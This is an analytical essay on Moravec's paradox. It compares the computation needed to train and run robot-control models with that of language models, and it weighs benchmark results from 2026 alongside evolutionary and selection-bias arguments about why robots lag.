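The largest robot models typically used about 1% of the training compute of the largest models in other fields. This figure overstates the computation spent on robotics, because Epoch included the earlier training of the networks that developers started from. The largest training effort it found for robotics alone took about 10²³ FLOP, roughly a sixth of GR00T N1.5's total. Epoch left out the computation used to generate artificial training data, and it left out some important models, including Gemini Robotics, for lack of information.

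These robots were much clumsier than people, so the figures show how much computation their developers used, not how much human skill would need. Recognising objects in photographs is a better test, because computers became good at it. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox but stopped after about 2012, when neural networks running on graphics processors improved it dramatically. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from that year, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. At one MIPS, and one instruction per operation, that is about 15,000 years of computing, so researchers in Moravec's day could not have used this method. Training GPT-3 at the same speed would take about 10 billion years.

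AlexNet only sorted photographs into a fixed list of categories, and a one-year-old can see far more. Still, training it to name objects took less than 1/600,000 of the computation needed to train a model to write passable English, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Moravec's paradox.

### Running a robot

According to *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), the largest language models have trillions of parameters, while most of the leading robot models have between 5 and 14 billion. A language model's answer is just as good if it arrives late, but a robot's late movement may no longer be right because its surroundings have changed. The manufacturer also has to pay for a computer in every robot. For both reasons, developers often choose the chip first and then build a model that fits it.

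Many robots divide the work between a large model that looks at the scene and plans, a few times a second, and a small one that turns the plan into movement hundreds of times a second. Simple formulas do the rest. In *End-to-End Language-Action Model for Humanoid Whole Body Control* (2026), the robot is a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. A neural network sets a target angle for each joint 50 times a second, and a controller works out how hard each motor should push 200 times a second:

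push = K₁ × (target angle − actual angle) − K₂ × joint speed

K₁ and K₂ are constants. The formula takes four operations per joint:

29 × 4 × 200 = 23,200 operations a second

Samuel's IBM 704 could do about 42,000 additions per second. So part of movement also needs very little computation, once something else has chosen the target angles.

The larger networks need much more, and some robots can't carry the necessary chips.

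| Model | Parameters | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Helix (Figure AI) | not given | on the robot |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (Google DeepMind) | not given | on the robot |
| π0.7 (Physical Intelligence) | 5 billion | off the robot, on one data-centre chip |
| DreamZero (NVIDIA) | 14 billion | off the robot, on two data-centre chips |

Google DeepMind (2026) pairs its on-board model with a separate one that plans tasks lasting several minutes. DreamZero needs the most computing power because it generates both the robot's movements and a video of what is about to happen. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that DreamZero had to be made 38 times faster to reach seven updates a second. The best chip made for robots is about a tenth as fast as one current data-centre chip, so DreamZero would manage less than one update a second on board. Batteries also limit on-board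 computing. A humanoid stores about 2 kilowatt-hours, which a single data-centre chip would use up in about an hour and a half, even if the robot stood still.

A robot's model also has to run the whole time the robot is working. Chiam and colleagues put each camera image at between tens and a few hundred tokens. If a model with 5 billion parameters handles 300 tokens five times a second, an hour takes:

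2 × 5,000,000,000 × 300 × 5 × 3,600 = 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

DreamZero puts thousands of tokens through its network for every 1.6 seconds of movement. With 5,000 tokens and a single pass each time, an hour takes:

2 × 14,000,000,000 × 5,000 × 3,600 / 1.6 = 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

If a language model's long answer takes 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and replaces an hour of a person's thinking, an hour of robot work takes about 16 times as much computation with the smaller model and about 90 times as much with DreamZero. The token counts are guesses, and the ratios fall to about 3 and 15 if the answer saves only ten minutes. Robots are slower than people, however, which raises the ratios. Robot models have needed much less computation to train than language models, but they probably need more to run for each hour of work.

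Controlling a robot directly with a large language model takes even more computation. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests by the data company Toloka in which GPT-6 Astra steered a two-armed robot using camera images. On a task that involved selecting objects, it succeeded in 90% of attempts, against 30% for conventional control software. Each attempt cost about $5, though a person can pick up an object in a few seconds. At $50 per million tokens, the price implied by Willison's figures for the Navier–Stokes proof, $5 would pay for 100,000 tokens, or ten long answers.

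### What robots could do by late 2026

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 and reported a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts, in the order the line needed them, and put them into the right containers. It succeeded 96% of the time. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or whether it kept pace with the line.

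The same month, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on a simulated Unitree G1. Each model practised ten household and industrial tasks five times each and could carry over only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of the 100 test episodes. Real robots would probably do worse, because a simulation includes worn gears and slippery floors only if someone programs them.

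GPT-6.2 Astra also did better on real robots. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports a test by the robotics company XDOF in which two-armed robots tried 16 tasks 30 times each (*GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

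Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several such tests. On the five tests tracked since January 2025, the best system succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. General-purpose language models now rank first and second, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. However, most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, the robots are slow, and the best systems cost the most to run.

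These language models may not control all of the movement themselves. In tests that Anthropic described in July 2026, models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. The scores from November suggest that later models may have improved on this.

### Why robots lag

One explanation is that robots need more computation than they get. Epoch AI doubts that training compute is the obstacle, because many of the best robot models come from companies that train much larger models for other purposes and could have used more compute for robots. Their choice could also mean that they saw no good use for more. The limits of the computer inside the robot are clearer, as DreamZero shows. The success of general-purpose models in 2026 also suggests that much larger-scale training helps, even when most of it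 has little to do with robots.

A second explanation is a shortage of data. Language models learned from text that already existed, but people have to create recordings of robots, often by operating the robots remotely. Eventual's *The limiting factor in physical AI isn't compute or architecture* quotes Kanishka Rao, who directs robotics at Google DeepMind, as saying that data on physical interaction is "not as big as the internet". Epoch reached the same conclusion, but mainly from conversations with experts and public comments, not from an experiment.

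Simulation might make up for the shortage of data. In March 2026 the research institute Ai2 announced models trained entirely in simulation that worked on real robots without further training. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* expresses doubt that simulation alone will be enough. If it is, making up the shortage will take computation, much as AlphaGo Zero used most of its computation to generate its own games.

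Robots might also struggle with physical tasks because of their bodies. Li argues that video doesn't capture what a grip feels like, and that models trained on video are weakest at contact and at soft objects. But in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a roboticist says he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots at Physical Intelligence learned both from camera images, after more demonstrations. The demonstrations are also evidence that the hardware is good enough, since a person operating the same arms remotely could already do the task. The doubling of scores at XDOF within two months also seems to have come from a better model rather than better arms.

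A robot's hands may still matter for fine work. On an earlier version of the Apollo robot, Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Screwing a bulb in requires lining up the thread, and better fingers, better touch or a better model might all help.

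The last explanation is that physical work demands higher reliability. If the 96% on the production line applies to each bracket, and the errors are independent, a set of ten comes out right only about two times in three:

0.96¹⁰ = 66%

A language model can rewrite a proof that a checker rejects, but a robot can't undo dropping a glass, so it needs to be more reliable. *The One Nine Thesis*, an essay optimistic about robots, says that they are slower than people and not generally 90% reliable at handling objects in the real world. Reliability can take a long time to achieve. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* notes that Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and its cars have only recently become a common sight. The need for reliability explains slow commercial use better than it explains low test scores, because a robot that fails at 59% of XDOF's attempts lacks more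 than the last few percent of reliability.

The evidence is strongest for a shortage of data and weakest for a lack of physical capability, at least on the tasks people have demonstrated. None of it shows that physical skill requires more training compute than language.

### Erdil's evolutionary argument

Moravec thought that perception and movement are hard to program because evolution has improved them for so long. Erdil thinks a skill is hard to match only if it is old and natural selection has also favoured it strongly. Basic communication is very old too, but computers communicate with one another much faster than people do. Selection for communication was weaker because being good at it brings an animal little advantage if the rest of its species is bad at it, while an animal that sees or runs badly soon dies.

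Erdil's estimates of the brain's computation imply that it learns by better methods than AI systems do. Its advantage should be greatest in the skills that have been under the strongest natural selection for the longest time, so AI systems need more data and computation to catch up on those skills than on newer ones, such as mathematics.

Erdil also argues that we can spot such skills without knowing their history, because evolution leaves little variation in abilities it has strongly favoured. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. People judge a task's difficulty partly by how far the best performers exceed everyone else, so they think chess is harder than walking. On this view, AI should tend to first master the tasks with the widest gap between the best people and average people who have trained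 for equally long.

In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science relatively early, along with software engineering, writing and music, and parts of high-level management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person too, but he did not consider their jobs as hard to automate because they don't need unusual dexterity. AI's mathematical proofs in 2026 fit the prediction well, and no robot that year could replace a plumber. But Playground found that robot skills were improving faster than coding skills in autumn 2026.

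Vision is harder for the argument to explain. It is about as old as movement, and selection has favoured it just as strongly, yet computers learned to recognise objects years before they wrote fluent English. Erdil's other condition is that AI does better on tasks where it can learn from much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. This can explain the early success with vision, since the internet holds vast numbers of pictures. But then the amount of data may explain much of what he attributes to evolution.

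Narayanan calls Moravec's evolutionary explanation highly dubious and complains that AI researchers often make claims about the brain without training in neuroscience or evolutionary biology. He suspects there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a system could learn without the older abilities it depends on. If so, reasoning is not really new, and a theory that treats it as new will underestimate how much computation it needs. Language models are some evidence against him, because they learned to reason well without moving a body. But they learned from text written by people with bodies, so they may have picked up much of that older knowledge indirectly.

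His other worry, a practical one, is that people who believe robotics will stay difficult feel safe from sudden progress, which he calls "false comfort". Most of the scientific ideas behind the breakthrough in vision existed before *Mind Children* came out, and the faster chips came later. He wrote this in January 2026, before robots' scores rose sharply that autumn.

### The tasks people forget

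Narayanan's more basic objection is that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then check whether the two are related. Instead, researchers talk about the tasks that interest them. Measuring the brightness of a picture and playing noughts and crosses are easy for both people and computers, so nobody mentions them. Predicting share prices and reading undeciphered ancient scripts are hard for both, so few serious researchers work on them.

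Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each group.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25 | 25 |
| Hard for people | 25 | 25 |

In this sample, a task's difficulty for people does not predict its difficulty for machines. But if we remove the 25 tasks that are easy for both and the 25 that are hard for both, every remaining task is hard for one and easy for the other, so the paradox appears to hold without exception.

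A post on the forum LessWrong makes the same objection, arguing that people notice and remember the cases that surprise them. Nobody is surprised that people and computers can both add single digits, or that both find it hard to plan the shortest route through many cities. The post concludes that how hard a task is for people has little to do with how hard it is for computers. Erdil disagrees because he thinks that brains and artificial neural networks work in basically similar ways, so the same tasks would be hard for both if natural selection had not improved some skills much more than others.

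The objection is convincing against the paradox as a general rule for predicting what AI will do next, but less damaging to Moravec's original remark, which reported a fact about particular tasks in his own time. It also applies to comparisons of computation, because the result depends on which tasks are compared. Reasoning needs less computation than movement if we compare playing checkers with folding laundry, but more if we compare proving the Riemann hypothesis with applying the formula for a robot's joints.

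### If language was so expensive

A defender of Moravec's paradox can cite the computation used to train language models as support. Few people in the 1980s expected that learning to write and reason in ordinary language would take 10²³ FLOP or more. If an ability that looked manageable took that much, physical skill, which looked much harder, may take far more. The estimates of the computation needed at run time also support the paradox, as does the large part of the human brain that deals with the senses and movement.

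This may be right, but the robots' failures so far are poor evidence for it. A model trained with 1% of a language model's compute and a much smaller share of its data would probably do badly whether or not its task needed more computation. For the same reason, the failures of one-MIPS computers did not show the minimum computation needed for vision. AlexNet also gives reason for caution, because image recognition had looked out of reach for decades but took less training than many abilities that had looked easier.

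If physical skill needs a hundred times as much training computation as Grok 4 used, or 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the comparison would favour Moravec. But Grok 4's training would still have taken 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so reasoning would need little computation only relative to physical skill.

It may also become harder to compare the computation needed for reasoning and for movement, because a single model can do both. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm with a set of paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. After five attempts the result was strikingly good. Astra also writes programs and proves theorems, and most of its parameters probably serve several of these abilities, so there is no obvious way to divide its training compute between reasoning and movement.
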